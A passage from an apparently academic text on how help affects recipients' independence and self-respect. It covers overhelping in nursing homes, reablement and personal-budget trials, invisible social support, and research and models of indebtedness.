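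Baltes and Wahl called this pattern the dependency-support script. It gives residents a reason to do less. A widow who puts on her own cardigan dresses alone, while her neighbour who waits for help gets a few minutes of company. The neighbour has learned that waiting reliably brings someone to her room, though her behaviour may look like learned helplessness.

The counts may exaggerate the residents' own part in this. Accepting help counted as dependent behaviour, so a resident was recorded as dependent when she let a carer wash her. In one of the Berlin studies, more than 80 percent of dependent self-care consisted of complying with someone else, and residents very rarely demanded help.

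Frail people need more help, but the pattern was much the same whatever residents' health, which suggests that carers did not adjust closely to what each person could do. The pattern was weaker in some homes. In one Berlin home, about half of what staff did supported independence or activities such as conversation, and 22 percent supported dependence. In two children's homes, people responded to independent and dependent acts in the same way. Baltes concluded that carers tend to assume that old people are incompetent.

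Baltes, Neumann and Zank (1994) tried to change the script by training carers from two Berlin nursing homes and a geriatric clinic. In ten group sessions, the carers learned about ageing, communication and ways to change behaviour. Each then planned how to help one resident relearn a task such as shaving, and a supervisor reviewed videos of this work with them. Afterwards, the 14 trained carers supported dependence less and independence more than 13 untrained ones, and their residents did more for themselves. But supporting dependence was still the most common thing the carers did.

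Hoek, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *The Support of Autonomy for Nursing Home Residents with Dementia*, observed the morning care of 55 people in Dutch nursing homes and found that staff took over tasks regardless of what each resident could do. In interviews for *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Chinese nursing assistants said that whether they took over tasks depended partly on what residents were willing to do and what they expected from care.

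Better training may achieve little if carers are in a hurry. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (Dannefer, Kelley and Okunade, 2026) describes a researcher, also a nurse practitioner, feeding a resident called Emily in a good American nursing home. Emily seemed interested in the food, so the researcher closed Emily's hand around the spoon and guided it a few times. Emily then ate a whole dish of pudding by herself. When the researcher reported this, staff and managers said they knew, but had no time.

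### When help reduces ability

Avorn and Langer (1982), in *Induced disability in nursing home patients*, tested experimentally whether carers' help makes people less able, which observation alone cannot prove. They randomly assigned 72 nursing-home residents, aged 78 on average, to three groups. All of them tried a simple jigsaw puzzle at the beginning and end. In between, one group had four practice sessions with extensive help, another had four with encouragement but very little help, and the third had none.

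The encouraged residents got better at the puzzle, whereas those who received extensive help got worse despite spending four sessions on it. The help seems to have cancelled any benefit of practice. Unlike much daily care, though, the jigsaw puzzle was not a necessary task, and the residents had not had years of help with it. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether they thought less of themselves.

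In the best-known experiment on control in old age, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin (1976) studied 91 residents on two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. The home's administrator told the 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for decisions such as how to arrange their rooms. They could choose a plant to look after and an evening to see a film. The 44 on the other floor heard that the staff were responsible for making them happy. Staff gave them plants that the nurses would water and told them which evening to see the film.

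Three weeks later, combined ratings by residents and nurses showed improvement in 93 percent of the first group and 21 percent of the second. In the first group, 48 percent said they felt happier, compared with 25 percent in the second. Ten people in the first group and one in the second entered a contest to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar.

Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and reported in 1977 that seven of the 47 residents in the first group (15 percent) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second (30 percent). They reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference. A z-score compares the size of a difference with what chance usually produces, and researchers commonly call a result significant if its z-score is above 1.96.

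Hall recounts in *Hotels and houseplants* that a year later, Rodin and Langer published a correction. It reduced the z-score to 1.73 and called the result "only marginally significant". If the two groups had the same underlying risk of death, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8 percent of the time. According to the trade publication McKnight's, the psychologist James Coyne pointed out that 848 scholarly works had cited the study but only six had cited the correction.

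Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, but the numbers do not show that either, because a study this small could easily miss a real benefit. Hall's objection to the design is stronger. The study randomized floors rather than individual residents, so any other difference between the floors, such as kinder nurses or healthier residents, could explain both the improvement after three weeks and the difference in deaths. The first group heard a talk, made choices and looked after a plant, so even a real benefit could have come from any of these.

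### Newer evidence on autonomy and reablement

*A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 18 studies of autonomy in nursing homes. Residents who experienced more autonomy tended to have greater well-being, with an average correlation of 0.33. Those who felt more controlled tended to have lower well-being, though the correlation was weaker, at −0.16.

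Bradshaw and colleagues counted feeling listened to, feeling capable and being close to other people as autonomy, along with making choices, so we cannot conclude from the result that choosing one's own breakfast raises well-being. The result may also arise because cheerful residents feel freer, or because healthier residents have more choices. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomized trials, too few to combine. One reported that support for autonomy reduced anxiety, and the other that it increased physical activity.

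Reablement is a more ambitious attempt to reverse overhelping. A team that usually includes nurses, physiotherapists and occupational therapists works with someone for a limited period, often up to three months, to help them manage daily tasks again. The person first chooses goals, such as showering alone or taking the bus. The team then works out what is stopping them, practises the task with them, and may change the home or provide equipment. The period ends with an assessment of how much ordinary care the person still needs.

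Two recent studies look encouraging, though neither had a comparison group. The first, *Positive changes after a reablement program for older people in the Netherlands* (Branderhorst-Pruijssers, Metzelthin and colleagues, 2026), followed 72 people who rated how well they performed the activities they had chosen to work on. Their ratings rose by 3.1 points on a ten-point scale, and they needed about two hours less nursing a week. In interviews, participants and staff also described greater self-confidence.

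The second, *Multidisciplinary Allied Health Reablement Model of Care for Older People* (Mo, Scrivener and colleagues, 2025), studied 50 Australians, most of them in nursing homes. Their physical performance improved slightly after 12 weeks, but their median quality-of-life score stayed at 16.

A Swedish randomized trial shows why such improvements can mislead. In *Interprofessional homebased reablement intervention for older adults in Sweden*, Gustafsson, Söderman and colleagues (2025) assigned 237 people who had applied for home care to either reablement or the usual services. Both groups improved by similar amounts. The table shows their averages three months after the programme ended.

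| Measure | Reablement | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life (0 to 100) | 70.0 | 67.5 |
| Own rating of performance in chosen activities (1 to 10) | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Hours of home care | 30.7 | 33.5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The second row uses the same questionnaire as the Dutch study, so a large rise in these ratings is weak evidence for reablement. People tend to apply for care at a bad time, for example after a hospital stay, and many then recover. They also choose to work on the activities that give them the most trouble, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

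The Swedish trial was large enough to detect a moderate benefit but not a small one. Usual care in Sweden also included rehabilitation, so reablement might achieve more where carers normally do everything. Branderhorst-Pruijssers and colleagues call the wider evidence inconclusive, with some studies reporting greater independence and better quality of life and others finding no effect. *Reablement in Residential Aged Care (Re-RAC)* (Philipson, Arvidsson Lindvall and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomized trial with 86 nursing home residents that will measure psychological well-being as well as daily activities.

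### Being able to do more and thinking better of oneself

None of these trials measured self-respect, and it need not improve when people can do more. One Australian participant said she felt "worthwhile" when she was asked what she wanted to do, before she had relearned anything. Another was upset because her mobility had got worse. For someone whose illness is progressing, a programme built around improvement may provide regular evidence of failure.

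How carers talk may affect self-esteem even when they do the right amount. A carer can encourage a man to shave himself, for example, and still humiliate him by praising him like a toddler. Lukas cites a study of an American nursing home in which 22 percent of the sentences staff addressed to residents were baby talk. In another study, among old people who disliked being spoken to this way, those who heard more baby talk had lower self-esteem. That is only a correlation, and staff may use more baby talk with residents who already seem unsure of themselves. But old people also rated their own communication skills lower after someone had spoken to them in a patronizing way.

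Old people may also accept help with some tasks, as Baltes pointed out, to save their strength for the ones they care about more. A retired teacher with heart failure might spend her whole morning getting dressed, or let a carer dress her and spend the morning reading. The dependency-support script is harmful partly because carers support dependence in everything, including the tasks people would rather keep doing themselves.

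For *Older adults' experiences of self-determination when needing homecare services* (2023), Bölenius, Lämås and Edvardsson interviewed 15 Swedes who received help at home. Some found it hard to accept that they needed others, although it could also be a relief. They could feel independent even with a lot of help if experienced staff knew how they liked things done. They felt subservient when staff didn't listen, for instance when someone refused a small request because it was not on the work list. One participant sent away a worker who had come to help with a meal but said his job was only to put the food in the microwave.

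These interviewees had all taken part in a programme meant to increase their say in their care, and home-care managers helped choose them, so they may not be typical. Still, their accounts suggest that people can need more help without feeling less independent, as long as they have a say in that help.

### Independence as directing one's own help

Disabled activists had made this argument long before. Polio had paralysed Ed Roberts from the neck down when he began studying at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1962. He lived in the campus hospital, where he and other disabled students later hired and instructed their own attendants. In 1972 Roberts and other activists founded the Center for Independent Living, which helped disabled people live in the community. Similar centres soon opened elsewhere.

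The independent-living movement claims that independence means controlling one's life, including the help one receives, rather than doing everything alone. Its supporters often compare two people who have difficulty dressing themselves. One spends two hours getting dressed alone and is then too tired to go out. The other directs an assistant, is ready in 15 minutes and goes to work. A therapist who scores people on daily tasks would call the first person more independent, but the movement would call the second more independent.

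People don't think less of a company director because someone else types her letters. On this view, a disabled man loses standing when others decide his bedtime, not when someone lifts him into bed. Autonomy-oriented help usually means teaching people to do things for themselves, but an assistant who follows a person's instructions can leave that person in charge without teaching them anything.

The movement's account of independence fits people who know what they want and can say so. Someone with severe dementia may be unable to hire or instruct anyone, although she can still refuse food by turning her head away from the spoon. The account is also about what independence ought to mean, and a man who accepts it may still feel ashamed that he cannot wash himself.

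### How a personal budget works

Self-directed support puts the movement's idea into practice. Details vary, but a public agency usually assesses how much help someone needs and converts this into a sum of money. The person then writes a plan for spending it, which a counsellor or social worker checks. The person recruits assistants, agrees their hours and tells them how to do the work. Many programmes pay a bookkeeping service to handle wages and taxes, and someone reviews the spending from time to time.

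Suppose an agency decides that a woman needs 20 hours of help a week, for which a care company would charge $20 an hour. She receives $400. She hires a neighbour at a total cost of $17 an hour, including taxes, and buys 22 hours for $374. The remaining $26 pays for a taxi to her choir. She also decides that the neighbour should put her to bed at nine instead of seven, when the company would have done it.

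### What happened when people received budgets

The largest test was the Cash and Counseling evaluation in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey. Between 1998 and 2002, about 5,600 adults who qualified for home care under Medicaid volunteered for it, along with about 1,000 children in Florida. Researchers offered a randomly chosen half an allowance that they could manage themselves, while the rest relied on the usual agencies. Most who hired someone chose relatives or friends.

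Barbara Carlson and colleagues (2007) compared the groups after nine months. In nearly every state and age group, people offered the allowance were more satisfied with their care and had fewer unmet needs. They were also more likely to be very satisfied with how they were spending their lives. They did not have more injuries or other health problems. Older people in Florida gained little, mainly because few of those offered the allowance received it.

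People offered the allowance gained more control over their care, but they were also more likely to receive paid care at all, since agencies could not always find workers. Some of their satisfaction may have come from getting help rather than from directing it. The participants had volunteered, so the results apply to people who like the idea of managing their own care. The evaluation did not measure self-respect, though life satisfaction is closer to it than the number of baths someone receives.

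England tested individual budgets in 13 local authorities between 2005 and 2007. Caroline Glendinning and colleagues (2008) interviewed 959 people about six months after they were randomly assigned to be offered a budget or not. Overall, those offered one felt more in control of their daily lives, but the effects differed between subgroups.

| Group | Main difference in the budget group |
|---|---|
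| People using mental health services | Better quality of life |
| Younger physically disabled adults | More satisfied with their help |
| People with learning disabilities | Felt more in control of daily life |
| Older people | Lower psychological well-being |

Older people may have done worse because planning and managing their own support felt like an extra burden. Many had asked for help during a crisis, and their budgets often covered little beyond washing, dressing and meals, so they had less choice. The interviews may also have come too early, before many people had their new support in place.

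A later survey by John Woolham and colleagues (2017) of people aged 75 and over in three English councils suggests that timing was not the whole explanation. People who received their budget as money valued the control, but their lives were not clearly better than those of people whose council managed the budget for them. People were not assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

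People can also gain control without managing money. Dannefer and colleagues describe an American care home that let residents decide when to get up, when and what to eat for breakfast, and whether to make it themselves. Deaths, infections and falls became less common afterwards. But the home also let people stay in the same room as their needs grew, and without a comparison group nobody can tell which change, if any, caused the declines.

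### Objections to putting recipients in charge

Someone who hires assistants has to advertise, interview, keep records and find a replacement when an assistant is ill. A disabled lawyer may not mind this work if it lets her choose who comes into her bedroom, but a man of 85 who has just lost his wife may find it worse than keeping to an agency's timetable. Bookkeeping services can take over some of the work, but the employer still has to tell an assistant when she is doing the job badly.

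Budgets can also expose people to new risks. An assistant may steal or stop coming, and it is hard for people to dismiss an assistant they rely on to get out of bed. Relatives may pressure a person into hiring them. The American evaluation found no increase in health problems, but it covered volunteers who had counsellors to check their plans. Interviews may also miss financial abuse, because people may not report it when the abuser is in the next room.

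Giving recipients control over their care can make their assistants' work insecure. Assistants often work alone for low pay, and they may have no manager to complain to. A daughter paid to assist her mother may be asked to keep helping after her paid hours end. If the scheme provides too little money for decent wages, it protects the recipient's self-respect partly by underpaying the assistant.

Letting people choose their assistants also lets them discriminate. Some of the Swedish interviewees did not want someone of the other sex to help them shower, and most people would respect that wish, since it concerns who sees them naked. Some also disliked having staff who struggled with the language. This may reflect a real difficulty in explaining what they need, but an employer could also use it as an excuse to turn away every immigrant.

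Recipients can have a say in their care without taking on all of this work. An agency can employ the assistants, pay them properly and arrange cover when they are ill, while the recipient chooses among the assistants, sets their hours and decides which tasks to keep doing without help. Many older people in England found managing a budget a burden, so an agency could start with this arrangement and offer the money to those who want to manage it themselves.

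## Deciding whether help should be noticed

The earlier studies of benefit claims examined what happens when other people can see that someone receives support. Psychologists have also asked whether the recipient should notice it. In their 2019 review, *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, Zee and Bolger define visible support as direct help that the recipient recognises as help, and invisible support as help so indirect that the recipient does not recognise it.

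### A puzzle about support

People who believe that others would help them tend to do better than people who don't. *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress* (Shrout, Bolger and colleagues, 2009) cites evidence that people who feel supported recover faster from surgery and have fewer depressive symptoms. But when researchers study specific acts of help, they often find no benefit, and sometimes people feel worse afterwards.

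This is partly because people need more help on bad days, and so get more of it. Another possible reason is that believing that help is available has none of the drawbacks of receiving it. A woman who knows her brother would lend her money can feel secure without having to ask him, owe him or wonder what he thinks of her.

### Diaries before the bar exam

Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler suggested a third explanation in *Invisible support and adjustment to stress* (2000). They studied couples in which one partner was preparing for the bar exam, which American law graduates usually have to pass to practise. Examinees kept a daily diary of their mood and whether their partner had supported them. Their partners separately recorded whether they had given support. Comparing the two diaries gives four kinds of day.

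| | Examinee reports support | Examinee reports no support |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner reports giving support** | Visible support | Invisible support |
| **Partner reports giving none** | Support that only the examinee noticed | No support |

Examinees tended to be more anxious and depressed the day after they reported receiving emotional support, such as reassurance. But they tended to be less depressed the day after their partners reported giving such support, once the researchers adjusted for whether the examinees had noticed it. The best days for an examinee's mood therefore seemed to be those when a partner gave support that the examinee didn't notice (the top right cell of the table).

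The pattern did not extend to every mood or every kind of help. Shrout, Herman and Bolger (2006) analysed the same diaries further and found no sign that invisible emotional support reduced anger or tiredness. Practical help did no clear harm even when examinees noticed it, and they tended to be less tired and more energetic after days when their partners reported giving it. This may be because cooking dinner for an examinee is less likely to suggest doubt about her chances than telling her not to worry.

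Other events could have produced some of these results. For example, as the exam approaches, examinees become more anxious and their partners more helpful. Shrout and colleagues report that the results stayed much the same after adjusting for the number of days left and for weekends. They also simulated data in which distress led to support, and found that their method would not have mistaken this for harm caused by support. The simulations did less to rule out an unrecorded event that increased both distress and support, but they suggested that such an event would have needed an implausibly large effect to produce the results.

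A later study had more than three times as many couples, who reported their mood every morning and evening. Gleason and colleagues (2008) used its data to examine changes within a single day. Examinees who received support tended to feel closer to their partners but also to be in a worse mood, and some people experienced both effects.

### What the two diaries cannot show

The diary studies inferred invisible support when two people disagreed about whether one had supported the other, which can happen for several reasons. A husband may have kept visitors away without telling his wife. He may have counted his usual evening cooking as support when she did not. He may also have exaggerated, or she may have forgotten.

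The wording of the question is another problem. The later study asked about support "for a worry, problem, or difficulty", and a calm examinee might answer no because she had nothing to worry about that day. Some days would then count as days of invisible support because she was already coping well. Adjusting for her mood that day reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Subtracting one person's rating from another's can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, Kroemeke and Kubicka (2018) asked 31 Polish couples to rate the support they gave and received on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured invisible support by subtracting the support one partner reported receiving from the support the other reported giving.

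Suppose a woman's score for invisible support is her husband's rating of his support minus her own rating of it. If both rate it at 3.5, her score is zero. If another woman rates her husband's support at 2 and he rates it at 3, her score is 1. The second woman appears to have more invisible support, even though her husband says he did less. If she is also more depressed, invisible support will look harmful, when the cause may be that she feels unsupported.

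Kroemeke and Kubicka found that invisible support had no general benefit for depression or sense of purpose, and they found some signs of harm in women. Support that people knew they had received was associated with a greater sense of purpose in both sexes and with less depression in women. The study used a single questionnaire, and only a third of the couples who had agreed to take part returned it, so the results are weak evidence that invisible support does harm. But they give no reason to expect it to help everyone.

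### Advice before a speech

Bolger and Amarel (2007) avoided the problem of mismatched diaries by controlling the help themselves. In three experiments, they told 257 women that they would have to give a speech at short notice and be evaluated on it. In two of the experiments, some participants received practical advice from another student, who was secretly working for the researchers.

When the advice was visible, the student told the participant that a good talk needs a summary at the beginning and a strong conclusion. When it was invisible, the student asked the experimenter whether a talk should have these, while the participant listened. Other participants heard no advice. In the third experiment, the student made reassuring comments, either directly or indirectly.

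Participants who received invisible support were the least distressed. Visible support either had no effect or made participants more distressed than they would have been without any support. Because the kind of support was assigned at random, participants' earlier mood cannot explain the difference.

Bolger and Amarel then tested two explanations. They found considerable evidence for the first, that visible support implied that the participant could not cope. Invisible support seemed to work partly because recipients thought others saw them as more competent. Bolger and Amarel found no evidence for the second, that visible support made participants compare themselves with a more capable student, although such comparisons are important in the threat-to-self-esteem model.

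These results fit the experiments in which children felt less able after a researcher decided that they needed help. They also suggest that a helper can often give the same information while causing less offence. But the participants were students facing a single speech, and the helper was a stranger. Someone who receives help with dressing every morning will notice it however tactful the carer is. The speech experiments also measured distress, which may pass within the hour, rather than self-respect.

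### When people need to see the help

Support that goes unnoticed can still fail to help. In *The Paradox of Received Social Support* (2009), Maisel and Gable asked 67 couples who lived together to report each day on the support they gave and received. Both visible and invisible support were associated with less sadness and anxiety, but only when the support was responsive, meaning it suited the recipient's needs. When people found their partners less understanding, they were sadder on days with more invisible support. A man who quietly does all the housework may still leave his wife lonely if she wants him to listen.

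Distress also affects whether visible support is welcome. In *When Visibility Matters*, Girme and two colleagues (2013) filmed 61 couples in New Zealand, mostly in their twenties, discussing something each partner wanted to change about themselves. Trained observers rated the partners' emotional support, counting open affection and reassurance as visible. Invisible support included describing how someone else had dealt with a similar difficulty and straightening the other person's clothes.

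Afterwards, recipients rated how much the conversation had helped them towards their goal, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra point of visible support was associated with a rating about 0.3 points higher among recipients who had found the conversation upsetting, and about 0.3 points lower among those who had stayed calm. When partners offered little visible support, upset recipients also felt much less supported than calm ones, so a helper who is too discreet may leave them feeling alone with their problem.

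Invisible support made no clear difference to how recipients rated the conversation. Girme and colleagues then telephoned them every three months for a year to ask how much progress they had made. Recipients rated their progress 0.36 points higher on a seven-point scale for each extra point of invisible support, while visible support made no clear difference. The result held after adjusting for relationship quality.

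This may be because people try harder when they don't feel that someone else is in charge of their progress. But the study didn't assign partners to behave either way, and a partner who tells a useful story at the right moment may also help in many other ways during the year. Recipients also judged their own progress. Those who felt more supported after the conversation made more progress too, so the study does not suggest that people do best when they think nobody is helping them.

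The most substantial newer evidence comes from *Does support need to be seen?* (2018), which combines three diary studies of 322 married couples. On days when people received visible support, they were more satisfied with the relationship but also more anxious. Invisible support had no clear effect on the same day, but people were more satisfied with the relationship the next day. In one study, they were also more satisfied the next day with helpful things their partners did, such as housework. Perhaps they had noticed some of the invisible support by then.

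The evidence is less encouraging for people who need help for years. In a diary study of 129 older couples in which one partner had type 2 diabetes, invisible support was not associated with better moods. Patients were less confident in managing the illness when their partners tried to influence their behaviour in ways the patients didn't notice. This is only a correlation, and partners may interfere more when a patient is struggling. Zee and Bolger's conclusion that invisible support is often more beneficial than visible support rests largely on evidence about short-term stress. A designer should not assume it applies to lifelong care.

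### The objection from honesty

Suppose a woman opens a bakery and her brother secretly pays people to buy her bread. She feels proud of her success, and a questionnaire would record high self-esteem and a good mood. But her own standard was to bake bread that people want, and she may not have met it. If she rents a second shop because the first seems to be doing well, she could lose her savings when her brother stops paying.

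Concealed help can protect someone's mood while leaving them wrong about what they have achieved. If the baker finds out, she may also start to doubt the customers who really did like her bread. Even if she never does, her brother has decided for her that she could not bear to fail, and has given her no chance to refuse his money. That is hard to reconcile with recognition respect, which includes treating her as the person in charge of her own life.

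Most studies measure self-respect as a feeling about oneself, and help that preserves the feeling does not damage self-respect in that sense. But the baker wants to be good at baking, not just to believe that she is. If she would be horrified to learn what her brother had done, her present contentment does not show that the arrangement respects her standards.

The objection doesn't apply to all unnoticed help. If a husband has a leaking roof repaired the week before his wife's exam and tells her afterwards, he has spared her a distraction, but she has still passed the exam herself. Honesty matters more when the help supplies part of what the person believes they achieved themselves, or when they will rely on a false idea of their abilities in later decisions. A man who thinks he can manage his medicines because a nurse secretly corrects his pillbox every evening could be in danger when he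 stays with his son.

### Tact instead of concealment

Tact means making help openly available without announcing that a particular person needs it. A teacher who notices that one pupil cannot structure an essay can explain the method to the whole class. A care home can put handrails along every corridor so nobody has to ask for one. The pupil and the residents can see the help they are using. Concealment, by contrast, depends on the recipient not finding out, and the helper may have to lie to keep the help hidden.

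The experiments support tact more than concealment, though they did not test either by itself. The women who overheard the advice knew what they had heard and who had said it. Any speech they based on it would still have been their own work, so the advice did not mislead them about what they could do. The partners in New Zealand also told their stories openly. In both cases the helpers did not suggest that the recipient could not cope.

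The speech experiments involved some deception, because the student only pretended to need an answer. A real helper could give the same advice truthfully by describing what had worked for them. None of these studies compared help that people could easily discover with help that someone had actively hidden, and none followed recipients who later learned the truth. So this evidence doesn't show that lying to recipients would improve their mood more than tact would.

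A home-care agency could apply this by agreeing with each client at the start which small things its staff will do without mentioning them every time, and keeping a list where the client can read it. Staff should still offer help openly when a client is upset, because reassurance seems to help most then. If a carer loosens jar lids before she leaves and the client asks why he has become stronger, she should tell him that she loosened them.

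## Letting recipients give something back

Tact can keep help from implying that the recipient is incompetent, but the recipient may still feel they owe something in return. A client who knows that his carer loosens his jar lids may be grateful to her and still feel uneasy that he does nothing for her, a feeling psychologists call indebtedness. Some recipients can relieve it by giving something back, but others, such as people who are dying, may never get the chance.

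### From unreturned gifts to indebtedness

The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued in *The Gift* (1925) that gifts are rarely free. In the societies he studied, such as those of Polynesia and north-western North America, people had to give, accept gifts and repay them. A chief who could not match a rival's gifts lost rank. Mauss thought that traces of this survive in modern life, and that a gift still lowers the person who accepts it without repaying it.

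The anthropologist Mary Douglas applies this to charity in her foreword to an English edition of Mauss's book. She writes that new staff at a foundation where she once worked soon learned that recipients do not like the giver. This is an impression from one office, and the experiments described earlier gave little support to the idea that people dislike their helpers.

In 1960 the American sociologist Alvin Gouldner generalised the idea as a norm of reciprocity, which requires people to help those who have helped them, and not to injure them. How much they owe depends on how badly they needed the help, how much the helper had to spare, why the helper gave it and whether the helper was free to refuse. In a 1966 experiment that Chung describes, participants worked harder for someone who had helped them than for someone else, especially if the help had been voluntary. In *Reciprocity*, a review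 of research on older people, Fyrand (2010) quotes Gouldner's phrase "the shadow of indebtedness" for the time between a favour and its repayment.

The psychologist Martin Greenberg described indebtedness as an unpleasant tension that people try to reduce, most simply by repaying. In 1968 he found that people were more willing to ask for help they needed if they expected to be able to return it. Chung reasoned that people who cannot repay might reduce the tension by thinking worse of the helper, but Chung's experiments, described earlier, did not support this.

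*Obligation, Donor Resources, And Reactions To Aid In Three Cultures* (Gergen, Ellsworth and colleagues, 1975) tested whether what a giver asks for in return affects what recipients think of the giver. Male students in the United States, Sweden and Japan played a betting game, and when they had almost run out of chips, another player sent them some. Each student got a note saying either that he could keep the chips, that he should return the same number later, or that he should return them with interest. In all three countries, students thought better of the giver who asked for the same number back than of the one who asked for nothing or the one who asked for interest.

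A loan may have pleased the students more than a gift because it implied that they could soon repay it. But Gergen and colleagues measured what the students thought of the giver, not what they thought of themselves, and every student could expect to repay a few chips. A family that has lost its house would find a loan harder to repay and might much prefer a gift.

### Guilt and obligation

Someone can feel indebted even to a helper who wants nothing in return. A woman whose friend drives all night to fetch her may feel bad about it, however often the friend says it was no trouble. *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness* (Gao, Jolly and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides indebtedness into guilt about burdening the helper and a felt obligation to repay. It proposes that recipients feel guilt, along with gratitude, when they think the helper acted out of care,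 and obligation when they think the helper expects something back.

Gao and colleagues first asked 1,619 Chinese students where their feelings of indebtedness came from. About 92 percent said they felt bad about burdening the helper, and 39 percent said they felt pressure to repay someone with ulterior motives. (They could choose both.)

The researchers then invited 108 students to play a game. In each round, the student faced 20 seconds of moderately painful electric shocks. An anonymous helper, a different one each time, had supposedly received 20 yuan (about $2.70) and decided how much of it to spend on shortening the shocks, by up to 16 seconds. A computer program had actually set the amounts. The student saw how much the helper had spent and estimated how much the helper expected back. The student could refuse the help in only half of the rounds. Finally, the student received 25 yuan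 and decided how much of it to give the helper.

Gao and colleagues varied the helper's apparent motive by telling students that some helpers had known they might be repaid, while others had believed repayment was impossible. Students could actually repay both kinds. After the game, the students rated how they had felt in each round.

| Students' reactions | Helper believed repayment was impossible | Helper knew repayment was possible |
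|---|---|---|
| Sense that the helper cared | Stronger | Weaker |
| Guilt and gratitude | Stronger | Weaker |
| Obligation | Weaker | Stronger |
| Indebtedness overall | Slightly stronger | Slightly weaker |
| Refused help when they could | 30% | 37% |

Telling recipients that they owe nothing may therefore make them feel less obligated but no less indebted, because they see the help as kinder and feel guiltier about what it cost. Most of these differences grew as the helper spent more.

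### The model and a worked case

Gao and colleagues summarized a recipient's motives in an equation. In simpler letters than theirs, the value to the recipient of repaying an amount R is

U = θS + (1 − θ)[φC + (1 − φ)O]

S is the share of the 25 yuan that the recipient keeps, and θ (theta) is how much they care about keeping it. C stands for communal concern, which combines guilt and gratitude because both make people repay more and their effects can't be separated in the game. O stands for obligation, and φ (phi) is the weight on communal concern compared with obligation.

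C is highest when the repayment matches how much the helper seemed to care, and O is highest when it matches what the helper seemed to expect:

C = −((25ω − R)/25)²

O = −((E − R)/25)²

In the model, H is the amount the helper spent, and E is the repayment the helper seems to expect. E equals H if the helper knew that repayment was possible, and zero if not. The helper's apparent care, ω (omega), is (H − κE)/20, where κ (kappa) is how much expecting repayment makes the help seem less caring.

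Suppose a helper spends 10 yuan, and the recipient has a θ of 0.2 and a κ of 0.4. If the helper expected nothing back, ω is 10/20, or 0.5. The recipient would then repay 12.5 yuan out of communal concern alone and nothing out of obligation alone. If the helper expected 10 yuan back, ω drops to (10 − 4)/20, or 0.3, and the two amounts become 7.5 yuan and 10 yuan. In both cases, the recipient's best repayment is the weighted average of the two amounts, minus about 3.1 yuan for self-interest.

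| Recipient | Repays a helper who expected nothing | Repays a helper who expected 10 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Moved mostly by communal concern (φ = 0.9) | 8.1 yuan | 4.6 yuan |
| Moved equally by both (φ = 0.5) | 3.1 yuan | 5.6 yuan |

The same favour can therefore affect two people in opposite ways. When Gao and colleagues fitted the model's weights to each student, the model explained about 79 percent of the variation in repayments.

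Guilt, gratitude and obligation all make people repay more, but they have different effects on whether people accept help in the first place. In a second equation, a recipient accepts if

θP + (1 − θ)[φω − (1 − |φ|)E/25] > 0

P is the pain relief on offer, as a share of the most that anyone could offer. φ ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive for people whose gratitude makes them more willing to accept help and negative for people whose guilt makes them less willing. Obligation always counts against accepting.

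Suppose the same helper spends 10 yuan, expects nothing back and offers half the greatest possible relief. For a guilt-prone recipient with a φ of −0.5, accepting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5 × 0.5), which is −0.1, so he refuses. Telling him again that he owes nothing would not help, since E is already zero. But if the helper could provide the same relief for 4 yuan, accepting would be worth 0.02, and he would accept. A grateful recipient with a φ of 0.5 would accept the original offer, which is worth 0.3 to her but would be worth only 0.06 if the helper expected 10 yuan back.

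The evidence for the guilt part of this second equation is weak. The equation predicted about 80 percent of students' choices, but did no significantly better than versions that left out either communal concern or obligation. Students were also less likely to refuse help that cost the helper more, although such help tends to cause more guilt. They may have wanted the extra relief, or felt that refusing a generous offer would be rude. The earlier questionnaire, in which students recalled real offers, provides better evidence. They thought accepting the help they had refused would have brought more guilt and obligation, and less gratitude, than students felt about help they had accepted. Some may have been justifying their refusals afterwards.

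In another study, Gao and colleagues scanned the brains of 53 players and found that communal concern and obligation were associated with activity in different areas. All of these studies used Chinese students, who may feel more guilt about favours than people elsewhere, and the game involved only a few yuan and a few seconds of pain. None of the studies measured self-respect. Someone who feels guilty about a friend's sleepless night does not necessarily think less of himself, and may be acting on his own standard of how considerate to be.

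Whether people ask for help also affects how obliged they feel. In *Importance of locus of help initiation and type of outcome* (1975), participants imagined being a student who received help. They felt most obliged when they had asked for it, but they also liked the helper most in that case. The effect on obligation is another reason for a provider to offer help routinely, so that people don't have to ask.

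Children seem to feel more guilt about being helped as they grow up. *From obligation-dominant to guilt-dominant* (2026) reports two experiments in which Chinese children aged 6 to 12 received help from others who did or did not expect something in return. Older children reported less obligation and more guilt. They were also more likely to want to be friends with a helper because they felt guilty, and the preference for helpers who expected nothing grew with age. Perhaps young children think of a favour mainly as something to return, and only later consider the burden on the helper. If so, telling a class that nobody has to do anything in return for their teacher's help might reassure a six-year-old more than a twelve-year-old.

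### When people cannot repay

Old and ill people often need more help than they can return. Fyrand found 20 studies of reciprocity in later life. Older people who gave about as much as they received, or more, tended to have better mental health than those who received more than they gave. This may be partly because illness makes people need more help and feel worse. Fyrand warns that the studies defined and measured reciprocity in different ways.

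Older people also judge what they owe differently depending on who helps them. In an American survey of 718 people aged 50 and over, the oldest were more comfortable receiving a lot from their children, apparently because they counted the help they had given them in the past. Friends and neighbours rarely have such a long history, and women over 65 in a study in and around New York preferred helping friends to being helped by them. A widow may therefore let her son pay her bills but refuse a lift from a neighbour.

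In Dutch group discussions reported in *Exploring the impact of social network change* (Vos, van Boekel and colleagues, 2019), older people agreed that they should not rely on their children, who had lives of their own. One woman had told her children after her husband's death, "I will never lean on you".

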